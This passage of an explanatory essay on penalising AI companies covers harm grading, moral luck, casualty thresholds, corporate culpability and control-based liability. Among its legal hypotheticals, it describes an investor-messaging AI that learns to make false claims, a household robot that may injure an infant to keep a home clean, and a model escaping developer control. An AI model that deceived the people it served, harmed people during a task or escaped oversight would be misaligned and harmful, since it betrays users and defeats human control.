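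### Which combinations of harm and culpability are missing?

The enacted rules use harm, fault and the other grading factors in different ways:

| Rules | Harm | Fault | Size of company | Duty broken | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Affects the amount | Affects the amount | Affects the maximum and the amount | Sets the maximum | Not listed |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Probably counts as part of gravity | Required for any fine | Affects the maximum | Same maximum for all | Not listed |
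| California | May count as part of severity | May count as part of severity | Decides who can be penalised | Same maximum for all | Same maximum each time |
| New York and Illinois | May count as part of severity | May count as part of severity | Decides who can be penalised | Same maximum for the main duties | Triples the maximum |
| UK data protection guidance | Part of the seriousness score | Part of the seriousness score | Affects the maximum and the starting amount | Sets the maximum | Aggravating factor |

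None of these rules gives a separate starting point for any combination of harm and culpability, and some combinations carry no penalty at all. If a developer takes reasonable care and its general-purpose model still contributes to many deaths, Article 101 does not allow a fine for the deaths. The American state laws don't allow one either if the developer has published its documents, reported honestly and followed its framework. In the English health and safety table, a large company that commits an offence with low culpability in the highest harm category still faces a starting point of £300,000.

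A company that knowingly ignores a deadly risk can often be penalised, but the maximum is no higher than for a much less harmful breach of the same duty. The three states therefore have almost no penalties reserved for breaches that combine the highest culpability with the greatest harm. In those states, a developer that deliberately broke its own framework and caused a catastrophe would face a maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

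## Should a near miss be penalised like a disaster?

Anyone designing a penalty grid for AI has to decide what counts as harm before ranking it. English courts can count the harm an offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. These three measures often give similar results for a robber but can give completely different ones for an AI developer.

Suppose two developers each sell an AI system that controls the chemicals in a city's drinking water. Neither tests what happens when a sensor fails. In the first city, a sensor fails, the system adds a poisonous dose, and 30 people die. In the second city, the sensors keep working until an engineer notices the fault in the system.

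If only the harm caused counts, the first developer is responsible for 30 deaths and the second for nothing. This measure needs no estimate of how likely the deaths were. But it excuses the second developer entirely and gives other companies a reason to take the risk whenever a disaster is unlikely.

If only intended harm counts, neither developer is penalised, since neither wanted to hurt anyone. Intention matters more for people who misuse AI, and for the occasional developer that builds a model for a criminal purpose, such as fraud. In those cases, a court can treat the offence as serious even if the scheme fails.

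The harm risked is the same for both developers, and it is the only basis for penalising the second. But it is hard to prove, because the developer usually knows more about the risk than anybody else, and a developer that avoids testing leaves the court with little evidence. When a company withholds its accounts, English courts may infer that it can pay any fine. They could similarly presume that an untested danger was likely, unless the developer shows otherwise.

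### The argument about luck

Philosophers discuss cases like the two water systems as problems of *moral luck*. Thomas Nagel describes a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979). The driver is guilty of recklessness if nobody is there, but if a pedestrian is there, the driver has killed someone, and most people blame the driver far more. Yet the driver had no control over who was on the pavement, and it seems unfair to blame people for things they cannot control.

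The case for punishing both developers alike is that they made the same choice with the same information, and the only difference between them is a sensor. Andrew Ashworth, a criminal law scholar who later chaired the Sentencing Advisory Panel, argued in *Taking the Consequences* (1993) that criminal liability should depend on what offenders intended or knew they were risking, rather than on how events turned out.

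Michael Moore, by contrast, argues in *The Independent Moral Significance of Wrongdoing* (1994) that people deserve more blame when their wrongdoing causes harm. He points out that luck also affects our choices, because it helps to determine our character and the temptations we meet. If luck cancelled blame for results, it would cancel blame for choices too, and nobody would deserve punishment. Moore also notes that people feel much guiltier when they have killed someone than when they have nearly done so. The first argument is stronger, because guilt might only show that killing someone is a terrible experience, and a company does not feel guilt.

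In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested a compromise, which is to see heavier punishment for results as a kind of lottery. Someone who exposes a victim to a one in 100 chance of death also accepts a one in 100 chance of the heavier punishment. On this view the two developers receive equal treatment because they faced the same odds, even though only one receives the heavier punishment. Lewis was not sure that this made the practice just.

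English law is inconsistent about how much luck should affect a sentence. The maximum for an attempted crime is usually the same as for the completed one, so offenders get little automatic credit for failing. But a death raises the maximum for dangerous driving from two years in prison to life. The health and safety guideline falls between the two. The fine starts from the risk of harm, but in the Whirlpool case a death still increased it about sevenfold.

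### What each approach does to incentives

A more practical way to compare the two approaches is by how well they deter carelessness. Suppose a careless release has a one in 100 chance of causing £1 billion of harm. A £10 million penalty for every careless release would cost companies the same on average as a £1 billion penalty imposed only when the harm occurs.

The larger penalty works only if the company can pay it, and the smaller one only if the authorities find the near misses. If the authorities find one in five, the penalty has to be £50 million to have the same average effect. They also have to estimate the risk. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that penalising companies after harm occurs works better when they understand the risks better than regulators do, while regulating them beforehand works better when they could not pay for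 the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions seem to apply to AI developers.

The case for penalising risk is much stronger for the worst catastrophes. A fine after millions of deaths would achieve very little, and no court would be left to impose one if an AI system killed everyone.

Near misses are hard to find unless companies report them. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. The post also criticises the bill for letting the government see a great deal but act only on large events.

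Heavy penalties for near misses could make companies hide them. A penalty grid would therefore need a large reduction for prompt reporting, and probably a separate, heavier penalty for concealment. With those in place, it seems reasonable to base the harm category on the risk and let actual deaths raise the penalty within limits. The second water company would then pay a substantial part of what the first one pays.

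### Ranking different kinds of harm

A grid also has to compare deaths with lost savings and leaked medical records. Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg's *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991) sets out the best-known method, which ranks crimes by how far each typically lowers a victim's living standard. Living standard here means the resources and capabilities people ordinarily need for a good life, including health and privacy as well as money.

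The method begins with the interests that the crime affects. Von Hirsch and Jareborg list four: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, and privacy and autonomy. The next step is to judge how deeply the crime cuts into the living standard:

| Level affected | What the victim loses |
|---|---|
| Subsistence | Survival, or basic human functions |
| Minimal well-being | A minimum of comfort and dignity |
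| Adequate well-being | An adequate, ordinary standard of life |
| Enhanced well-being | Something above the adequate standard |

Crimes that threaten a victim's subsistence rank as the most harmful, but a crime ranks lower if it only risked the harm. The ranking is based on a typical victim because assessing the effect on each person would be unmanageable, though a court can still adjust for an unusual victim.

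This works well for much of the harm that AI systems could do to individuals. For example, poisoned water threatens subsistence, while a leak of someone's psychiatric history may seriously damage their privacy and dignity without threatening their survival.

Ranking harm by its effect on a typical victim's living standard works less well for many small losses. Suppose an AI pricing system overcharges five million customers by £10 each. The total is £50 million, but no typical victim's living standard changes noticeably, so the offence ranks near the bottom. If the system had instead taken £100,000 from each of 500 pensioners, the total would be the same but the offence would rank much higher. The method is right to separate these cases. However, von Hirsch and Jareborg designed it for crimes against individual victims, and it has no rule for adding victims together, so overcharging five million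 customers ranks the same as overcharging five.

Adding up the money would fix this, but few people would accept the result. British transport planners value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so on a purely financial scale the £10 overcharges would be as bad as about 25 deaths.

Victoria Greenfield and Letizia Paoli's *A Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes* (2013) extends the living-standard idea to businesses, governments and the environment, and assesses how severe a harm is separately from how often it occurs. An AI penalty grid could similarly use severity to choose the category and the number of victims to adjust the penalty within it. Millions of small overcharges could then bring a large penalty without counting as worse than a death.

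### A small chance of a catastrophe

The number of victims matters most when a whole population could die, and the health and safety harm table is poorly suited to such cases. For a large company with high culpability, the starting point for a low likelihood of death is £540,000. Exposing many people to that risk may raise the starting point to £1.1 million, whether the number exposed is ten or ten million.

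The Sentencing Council recognises that more people means more risk, and a judge could go above the range in an extreme case. But the table can also rank two dangers in the wrong order. A medical chatbot with ten million users might give each of them a separate one in a million chance of receiving fatal advice. About ten people would probably die, and at least one almost certainly would. A court could reasonably call that a high likelihood of death, which is harm category 1, with a starting point of £2.4 million.

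Another model might have a one in 1,000 chance of helping somebody start an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, a thousand times as many as for the chatbot. But a court would probably call the likelihood low, so the starting point would be £1.1 million at most. The table cannot reflect that all the deaths would occur in a single disaster.

A table for AI would need to separate how many people one event could kill from how likely the event is, with numbers for both. Multiplying them gives the average number of deaths:

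| People one event could kill | 1 in 10 chance | 1 in 1,000 chance | 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |

The penalties would not have to rise as fast as these figures. Most steps in the existing fine table roughly double the starting point. As an illustration, if each tenfold increase in the number of people also doubled it, going from ten people to ten million would multiply £540,000 by 64, to about £35 million. This shows how little the present table allows for scale.

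The likelihood of harm is hard to estimate. Experts may disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the penalty would depend on which expert the court believed. Very large harms would also dominate the calculation even when they are very unlikely. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth equals 8,000 expected deaths, so a prosecutor could put almost any advanced model near the top of the table by speculating about extinction.

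It may be better to grade a near miss by what went wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. An event that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if enough safeguards failed. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs power station in Spain was rated level 3 because it disabled safety systems, although no radioactive material escaped. The scale is meant to inform the public rather than to set fines, but a court could similarly ask which of an AI system's safeguards failed, how many were left, and how many people the next failure would have endangered. Engineers can answer those questions with logs and test results, so the answers would be less speculative than an estimate of the probability of extinction.

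### A fixed line at 50 casualties

American legislators have mostly set a cutoff for catastrophes rather than grading them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, U.S. bills identify catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage.

The line became controversial in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack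 or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court.

This is a threshold for stopping a model and does not set a penalty. Anthropic's earlier policy framework did propose penalties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes them as tied to worldwide annual revenue and rising with repeated violations.

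Critics attacked the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage apparently wouldn't be a problem. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calling the conditions for intervention an "absurdly high bar". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

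Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law, that it would not free companies from liability, and that the government would keep its other powers. He defended a meaningful legal test because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws.

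Cimino compared the blocking power to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that those dangers are ordinary, while some mistakes with frontier AI could never be undone. The same objection applies to borrowing the English health and safety table, which has no higher level for harm that a society could not recover from.

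Cimino is right that a company below the line could still be sued and be subject to other laws. A fixed line is also easier to defend for a blocking order than for a penalty, because a court must either stop a model or not, but can set a fine at any amount. If a penalty tier began at 51 casualties, one more injury could multiply the fine without any change in the company's conduct. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the line concerns anticipated harm rather than the number of people exposed. A court would therefore still have to predict how many people a near miss might have hurt.

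The draft also counts only harm "arising from a single incident". A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 2,000 people in separate homes over a year might never reach the threshold, even though one fault caused every death. A better rule for penalties would add up all the deaths and injuries that the same fault caused or risked.

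## Can an AI company be culpable in the way a robber is?

In a robbery, the person who chooses to use force also uses it and goes to prison for it. When an AI system hurts someone, the engineers who trained it, the managers who released it and the shareholders who pay the fine are different people, and perhaps none of them wanted anyone to get hurt.

Some of these difficulties arise with any large company. Courts have convicted companies for well over a century, and the law has rules for deciding what a company knew and how heavily to fine it. The newer difficulties are that an AI system can do things nobody told it to do, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and that a court cannot put it on trial.

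### Harm that nobody intended

The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that investors sign more agreements when it makes false claims about the company's products, so it makes them. No employee reads the messages before they go out, and nobody at the company knows about the false claims.

The Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain financial agreements. If a salesman had written the messages, prosecutors could charge him. They cannot charge the AI system, so they must show that the company knew the statements were false, or was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. The Commission thinks either could be hard to prove. The company knew that the system was writing to investors but not what any message said,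 and it may have thought that false statements were very unlikely. If the prosecution fails, there is a liability gap in criminal law, because investors have lost money and nobody has committed a crime.

However, somebody did decide to let the system write to investors unchecked. A court can ask what the company knew about such systems at the time, and the Commission itself says it is well known that AI systems invent facts. Whether it was unreasonable for the company to take the risk depends partly on how much effort it would have taken to avoid it. Reading one message in 50 would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the problem within days.

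On this view, the case is more like the accident at Nestlé's factory than a robbery. Nestlé fell short of a proper standard but didn't mean any harm. Parliament could write AI offences in the same way. But the company would then be convicted of carelessness, and its penalty should be lower than for a company that told its sales staff to lie.

Using an AI system to cause harm makes little difference to the culpability of someone who intends that harm. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, compare a person who programs an AI system to break the law with an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs. The law treats the child as an innocent agent and the adult as the criminal. A developer that builds a model to commit fraud is therefore culpable in much the same way as a robber.

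### Whose mind counts as the company's?

A company has no thoughts of its own, so if an offence requires knowledge or intention, the court has to treat some person's state of mind as the company's. Lawyers call this attribution, and the problem is much older than AI.

Under the older rule, a crime could be attributed to a company only through its "directing mind and will", in practice the people at the very top. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco of a charge over a misleading price for washing powder because the branch manager who had failed to check the shelves was too junior to count as Tesco itself. Ashurst's *UK Government Proposes to Extend Corporate Criminal Liability to All Crimes* explains that courts read the rule so narrowly that large companies were extremely difficult to convict. Small firms were easier to convict because their owners usually made the decisions.

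The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for certain economic offences. If a senior manager commits one of them while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company is guilty too. According to Hunting and Lace (2025), a senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it, or in deciding how to run it.

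Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the senior manager rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026). A company cannot use its good procedures as a defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026), but their quality can still affect the sentence, so the culpability category may now matter more.

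The new rule could matter to AI companies because the head of safety at a large developer might not have been its directing mind but would probably be a senior manager. If the head of investor relations in the Law Commission's example discovered the false statements and let them continue, the company could now be guilty as well.

But a senior manager must first have committed an offence. Suppose one manager knows that the system sometimes makes false claims, and another knows that nobody checks its messages. Each may know too little to be guilty, and the rule does not allow prosecutors to combine what the two know. It is also uncertain how far down a company the term "senior manager" reaches. Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* reported in February 2026 that prosecutors had not yet used the 2023 rule in any publicised case.

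Parliament has also created "failure to prevent" offences, for bribery in 2010 and for fraud in 2023. A company covered by these offences is guilty if an employee, agent or other associated person commits the crime for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such crimes. Prosecutors need not show that anyone senior knew about the crime.

This seems a promising model for AI because it asks whether the company took proper precautions. As the offences stand, though, a person must commit the underlying bribery or fraud. An AI system is not a person, so the company in the Commission's example would probably escape:

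| Route to conviction | What prosecutors must show | Would it cover the false statements to investors? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Someone at the very top committed the offence | Only if that person knew of the false statements or was reckless |
| Senior manager | A senior manager committed the offence | Only if a senior manager knew or was reckless |
| Failure to prevent fraud | An associated person committed fraud for the company's benefit | Probably not, because no person committed fraud |
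| Health and safety duty | The company exposed people to a risk to their health or safety | No, because the harm was financial |

Parliament could close this gap with an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, and a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. A company would then have to explain how it had trained, tested and supervised the system. This seems fair, since the company has most of the evidence.

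### Proving what caused the harm

It is usually obvious that a robber caused a victim's injuries. The Law Commission's example of an AI system is a household robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They tested it rigorously an enormous number of times, and it never hurt anyone. Then, while cleaning a customer's home, it injures an infant. Nobody can tell whether the robot misidentified the child as rubbish or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could no longer make a mess.

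A claimant who sues for negligence must show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The makers could say that nothing in the tests suggested it would happen. The Commission replies that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that nobody has to foresee exactly how the harm will happen. A robot that moves around a home with a baby in it might foreseeably hurt the baby in some way.

The makers could still win if they took all reasonable precautions, because they would not have breached their duty of care, and foreseeability alone does not make them liable. The Commission also sees a risk of stretching foreseeability too far, because with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If every harm is foreseeable, the foreseeability test no longer separates careful developers from careless ones, and liability depends entirely on whether they took enough care.

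A claimant or prosecutor must also show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's failure. If the makers had never tested the robot around crawling children, the claimant or prosecutor would have to prove that such tests would have revealed the fault, and in a criminal trial they would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. This could be impossible if nobody understands why the robot acted as it did. Experts are expensive, and the makers may refuse to disclose technical details they regard as trade secrets.

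Offences based on risk, such as those under health and safety law, avoid much of this problem because prosecutors do not have to prove that the danger caused an injury.

An AI system may be easier to investigate than a robber in one respect. If its makers have kept the exact software and the sensor data, investigators can replay the scene thousands of times with and without a missing safeguard, which they can't do with a robbery. If the robot struck the child in 40 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in none with it, that would be strong evidence that the omission mattered, even if nobody could explain the robot's "reasoning". Abbott and Sarch warn that it may be impractical to keep every earlier version of a system and its data. A penalty scheme would probably have to require companies to keep these records for their riskiest systems, and let courts draw conclusions against companies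 that had not.

### Many contributors, each slightly at fault

Hundreds of people may work on a large AI model. One engineer shortens a test, another misreads the results, and a manager who trusts both of them approves the release. Each mistake may be minor even if the result is a disaster. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that complex technology makes the problem worse by dividing tasks among people and machines that affect each other.

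Ordinary companies have the same problem. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its owner collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the guilt of any one person whom the law treated as the company. Under the 2007 corporate manslaughter law, prosecutors can instead rely on gross failures in how senior management organised the company's work. A court can therefore find a company seriously at fault even if each employee made only a small mistake.

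But AI may create a further problem. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, and so are not morally responsible for it. Nobody on the ferry had to predict the behaviour of a machine that was still learning. If Matthias is right, nobody is to blame, even when the company is considered as a whole.

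This argument seems too strong. A developer may be unable to predict a particular error but still know roughly how often its model makes serious ones. If tests show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a developer that releases it to ten million people can expect many dangerous answers. It can decide whether that risk is acceptable, and a court can judge that decision. The argument is more convincing when careful testing did not reveal the risk.

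Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* that when something terrible happens, people want to punish somebody who deserves it, but after an accident with an autonomous robot there may be no such person. Compensation funds or strict liability can get money to victims, but they cannot provide someone who deserves punishment. Danaher also argues that even when programmers are partly to blame, the blame is divided among a large team, and each person's share is too small to match the gravity of a death.

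It might help to make senior managers answerable in advance for whatever their robots do, as military commanders may be for their troops. Danaher has three reservations. First, this could be unfair to managers who don't know what their robots are doing. After the Second World War, an American military commission condemned the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' crimes, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and did not know about the crimes. Second, strict rules could discourage the development of robots that would save lives. Third, the rules would be hard to apply to software written by scattered volunteers.

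Danaher reserves retributive blame for intention, recklessness and gross negligence. English courts also punish ordinary negligence, so their method would leave fewer cases unpunished. But the fines may look small beside the harm. Whirlpool's £300,000 fine after a man's death was roughly proportionate to its low culpability, yet a bereaved family could easily find it insulting. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fines on banks did not satisfy the many people who wanted individual bankers punished. It is less clear what would satisfy the victims of AI systems. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) discuss open questions raised by the public desire to punish AI.

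A court or company might make a scapegoat of someone, such as a junior engineer who signed the last form. It would be better to accept that some terrible accidents involve little culpability. The Law Commission similarly points out that people and companies already cause some harm for which nobody is liable. It thinks a liability gap needs filling only if the gap defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

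Building and using an AI system can also involve several companies. In the Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, one firm supplies the underlying model, another adapts it, a third prepares the data, and a healthcare provider uses the result on patients. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care, but it may have acted reasonably by using the system as intended. It is less clear whether the other firms owe the patients a duty of care.

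The House of Lords dealt with liability along a supply chain in Donoghue v Stevenson (1932). A woman said she had found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer, and the court held that the manufacturer could owe her a duty of care even though she had not bought the drink from it. Courts could develop duties for AI developers in the same way, but this might take many years and require claims from a fair number of injured people.

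### Who suffers when a company pays?

A robber serves his own sentence, but a company's fine comes from money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, staff, customers or investment. If the managers who took the risk have already left with their bonuses, the fine may cost them nothing. Section 250 could be even harsher on shareholders. Osborne Clarke notes that a company can be liable even when it was the victim of its own senior manager's crime, so its shareholders might lose money to the crime and then again to the fine.

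This objection applies to every corporate fine, and it does not seem decisive. Shareholders gain when a company saves money on safety, so it is reasonable for them to lose when it is fined for doing so. They also choose the directors, though a small investor has almost no influence. Prison also hurts innocent people, such as a robber's children, and courts take some account of this. English courts also consider how a fine would affect employees and customers. Under health and safety law, they can punish directors whose consent or neglect led to the company's offence.

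Personal factors such as youth and coercion are harder to transfer to a company, although some have rough equivalents:

| Factor for a robber | Possible equivalent for an AI company | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Youth or immaturity | A new company with little experience | Badly, because the company chose to enter a dangerous business |
| Coercion | A government order to supply or alter a system | Fairly well, if the company objected and had no real choice |
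| Remorse | Early admission, repairs and help for victims | Well, although the motive may be commercial |
| Previous good character | A long record of safe releases | Well, if the staff and safety systems are still in place |

Commercial pressure should not count as coercion. An AI developer may feel it has to release a model before a rival does, but it can decide not to, and nobody has threatened it with violence. If courts reduced penalties because the market was competitive, developers could expect the largest reductions when they were rushing the most to release models.

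A company's identity can also change in a way that a person's cannot. Ten years after a conviction, every manager involved may have left. The company may have become much safer, or new owners may have dismantled the safety team while keeping its good reputation. Courts would therefore need to ask whether a company's record still reflects how it works.

### Should courts punish the AI system itself?

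English law cannot convict an AI system because the system has no legal personality, the status that allows a person or company to have legal rights and duties. Parliament could change this. The Law Commission notes that legal systems have given some form of personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

To find the strongest case for punishing AI, Abbott and Sarch imagine a system that buys supplies for university students and learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, which kills several of them. Everyone who built, bought and used the system took reasonable care, and nobody could have foreseen the purchase. They call this a Hard AI Crime because the system did something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human is culpable.

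A court could order the AI system to be destroyed. This would probably not deter other AI systems, which are not designed to respond to criminal penalties, but it would cost the owners money and give other developers a reason to take more care. A conviction could also show victims that the state took their suffering seriously.

Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine cannot have a guilty mind by pointing out that a company doesn't have one either, and that the law attributes its employees' states of mind to it. That works less well in a Hard AI Crime, because there is no guilty human mind to attribute. Courts would have to decide directly whether the system had intentions or knowledge, or Parliament would have to create strict liability offences for machines. Abbott and Sarch also assume that AI systems have no feelings or interests, so punishment cannot be unfair to them. If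 that is wrong, destroying a system would need much more justification.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that courts should not punish AI. Punishing it would require major changes to criminal law, encourage people to think of machines as human, and perhaps lead to AI systems gradually gaining rights. Satisfying a public demand for revenge could also legitimise mob justice.

The Law Commission sets out the wider arguments for and against giving AI systems legal personality, without recommending it. Legal personality might fill liability gaps, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems a reason to behave safely. But developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and a system would need its own money before it could meaningfully pay a fine or damages.

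The innovation argument and the shield objection describe the same effect, since a developer can be free of liability only if somebody else bears the loss. A company could put a dangerous system in a separate legal entity with £1,000 in the bank and leave victims to claim against that entity. The argument about incentives is weak for present systems, because a court that wants an AI system to behave differently could more simply order the company to retrain it or switch it off.

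Abbott and Sarch prefer to name a "Responsible Person", either an individual or a company, for each AI system. For a commercial product this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. The law would define duties to supervise the system, and the Responsible Person would commit an offence by breaking them negligently or recklessly. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about strict criminal liability because it could punish someone who had done nothing wrong, and they would use it only as a last resort.

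This proposal fits the English method fairly well. A court could assess how far the Responsible Person fell short of its duties, as it does for an employer, without attributing a state of mind to the machine. If the Responsible Person had taken every reasonable precaution, as in the example of the radioactive material, there would be no punishment. Victims would then need another source of compensation, and Abbott and Sarch suggest a fund paid for by a tax on AI, similar to the American fund for people injured by vaccines.

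## Can degree of control stand in for culpability?

When nobody at the companies involved had a guilty mind, a court could ask which company could have prevented the harm. Penalty tiers might then rise with the degree of control each company had over the AI system. Control is easier to prove than intention because it leaves records, and several companies can share it.

However, being able to prevent harm is different from being to blame for it. Whirlpool controlled the factory, the conveyor and the work permits when Clive Dalley died, yet the courts found low culpability because its safety systems were mostly sensible. Tiers based only on control would place a careful developer in a higher tier than a reckless deployer with less control.

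### The parts of control

Control has at least five parts that a court could examine separately. The table shows who usually holds each one. The last column covers *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers.

| Part of control | Developer that runs its own model | Deployer | User | Publisher of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and training | Nearly all | Some, if it retrains the model | None | Nearly all, but only until publication |
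| Safety settings | Sets the outer limits | Chooses settings within those limits | Gives instructions, and may try to evade the limits | None over downloaded copies |
| Knowledge of dangerous abilities | Usually the most | Its own tests and what the developer discloses | Usually little | Usually the most at publication, less later |
| Monitoring | Activity on its own servers | Activity in its own product | Their own sessions | None over downloaded copies |
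| Correction and shutdown | Can change or withdraw the model everywhere | Can disconnect its own product | Can stop their own session | Can issue a new version but not recall the old one |

The amount of control a developer or deployer has can vary. A retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is a deployer with nearly all the control a developer would otherwise have. A developer that promises not to keep a business customer's data gives up some of its ability to monitor how the model is used.

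Each part leaves evidence. Training records show what the developer rewarded, configuration logs show who loosened a safety setting, and test reports show what the company knew. A company can prove in a timed drill that it is able to shut a system down. But the company holds most of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that favours strict liability for the most powerful models, objects that victims "can't prove what they can't see". Courts could partly answer this objection by presuming that a company had any control it refused to document.

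The other four parts of control are powers over the system, while knowledge determines how blameworthy a company is for failing to use the powers it has. A deployer that could have disconnected a dangerous agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) is much less to blame if it had no reason to think the agent dangerous than if it had read the warnings. A control test that includes knowledge therefore already includes part of culpability.

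Under American negligence law, courts would consider similar evidence. The law professor Ryan Calo expects courts that see AI as socially useful to reject strict liability for its makers, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Claimants would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

### Laws that already divide responsibility

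English law already has a test based on partial control. Section 4 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes duties on each person who has control "to any extent" of premises where other people's employees work. Each must take the precautions reasonable for someone in their position, so the owner of a building and a contractor running part of it can both be responsible.

In 1989 the House of Lords considered how far this duty goes, after a fire killed a contractor's employee who was cleaning a paint-spraying booth at an Austin Rover car factory. The contractor's staff had broken safety instructions in ways that Austin Rover had no reason to expect, and the Lords held that the company did not have to guard against those breaches. Austin Rover had a duty because it had control, but how much it had to do depended on what it could foresee. The same approach would suit a developer whose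 customer misuses a model.

Other tests depend on whether someone took over control. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidance on general-purpose models, a company that retrains somebody else's model normally counts as a developer only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

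That figure is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Removing the safety limits from an open-weight model can take a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. Someone who does this might contribute more to a disaster than the developer, yet stay far below the threshold.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, has a more flexible rule. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over harm. A deployer would become liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, and the modification or misuse caused the harm. A clinic would probably count as a developer if it retrained a wellness chatbot to prescribe drugs, but not if it used the chatbot as instructed.

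Intentional misuse is evidence of both control and blame, but modification is evidence only of control, since a clinic might modify a chatbot very carefully. This distinction matters less for a bill about lawsuits, which mainly has to determine who pays, than it would for a penalty grid.

The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Vered Horesh of the AI company Bria supports the bill but says its greatest value lies in setting clear standards for development rather than in punishment after the fact.

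Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed something closer to a pure control test. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the proposal would hold AI companies criminally responsible when their chatbots take part in crimes. The proposal relies on "practical control", which seems to mean the actual ability to change a chatbot's behaviour, regardless of the companies' contracts. Uthmeier announced it on 8 September 2026, and the Florida legislature's next regular session does not begin until March 2027.

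Looking past the contracts is sensible, because a large developer could otherwise make its customers accept responsibility for faults they cannot fix. But a developer with practical control of a chatbot doesn't control its users, and if there are hundreds of millions of them, some will use it to plan crimes. Under English law, somebody who helps with a crime is normally guilty only if they intended to help. Without a similar limit, a test based on practical control would make a developer responsible for crimes it knew nothing about and had taken care to prevent.

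### The driver who is no longer driving

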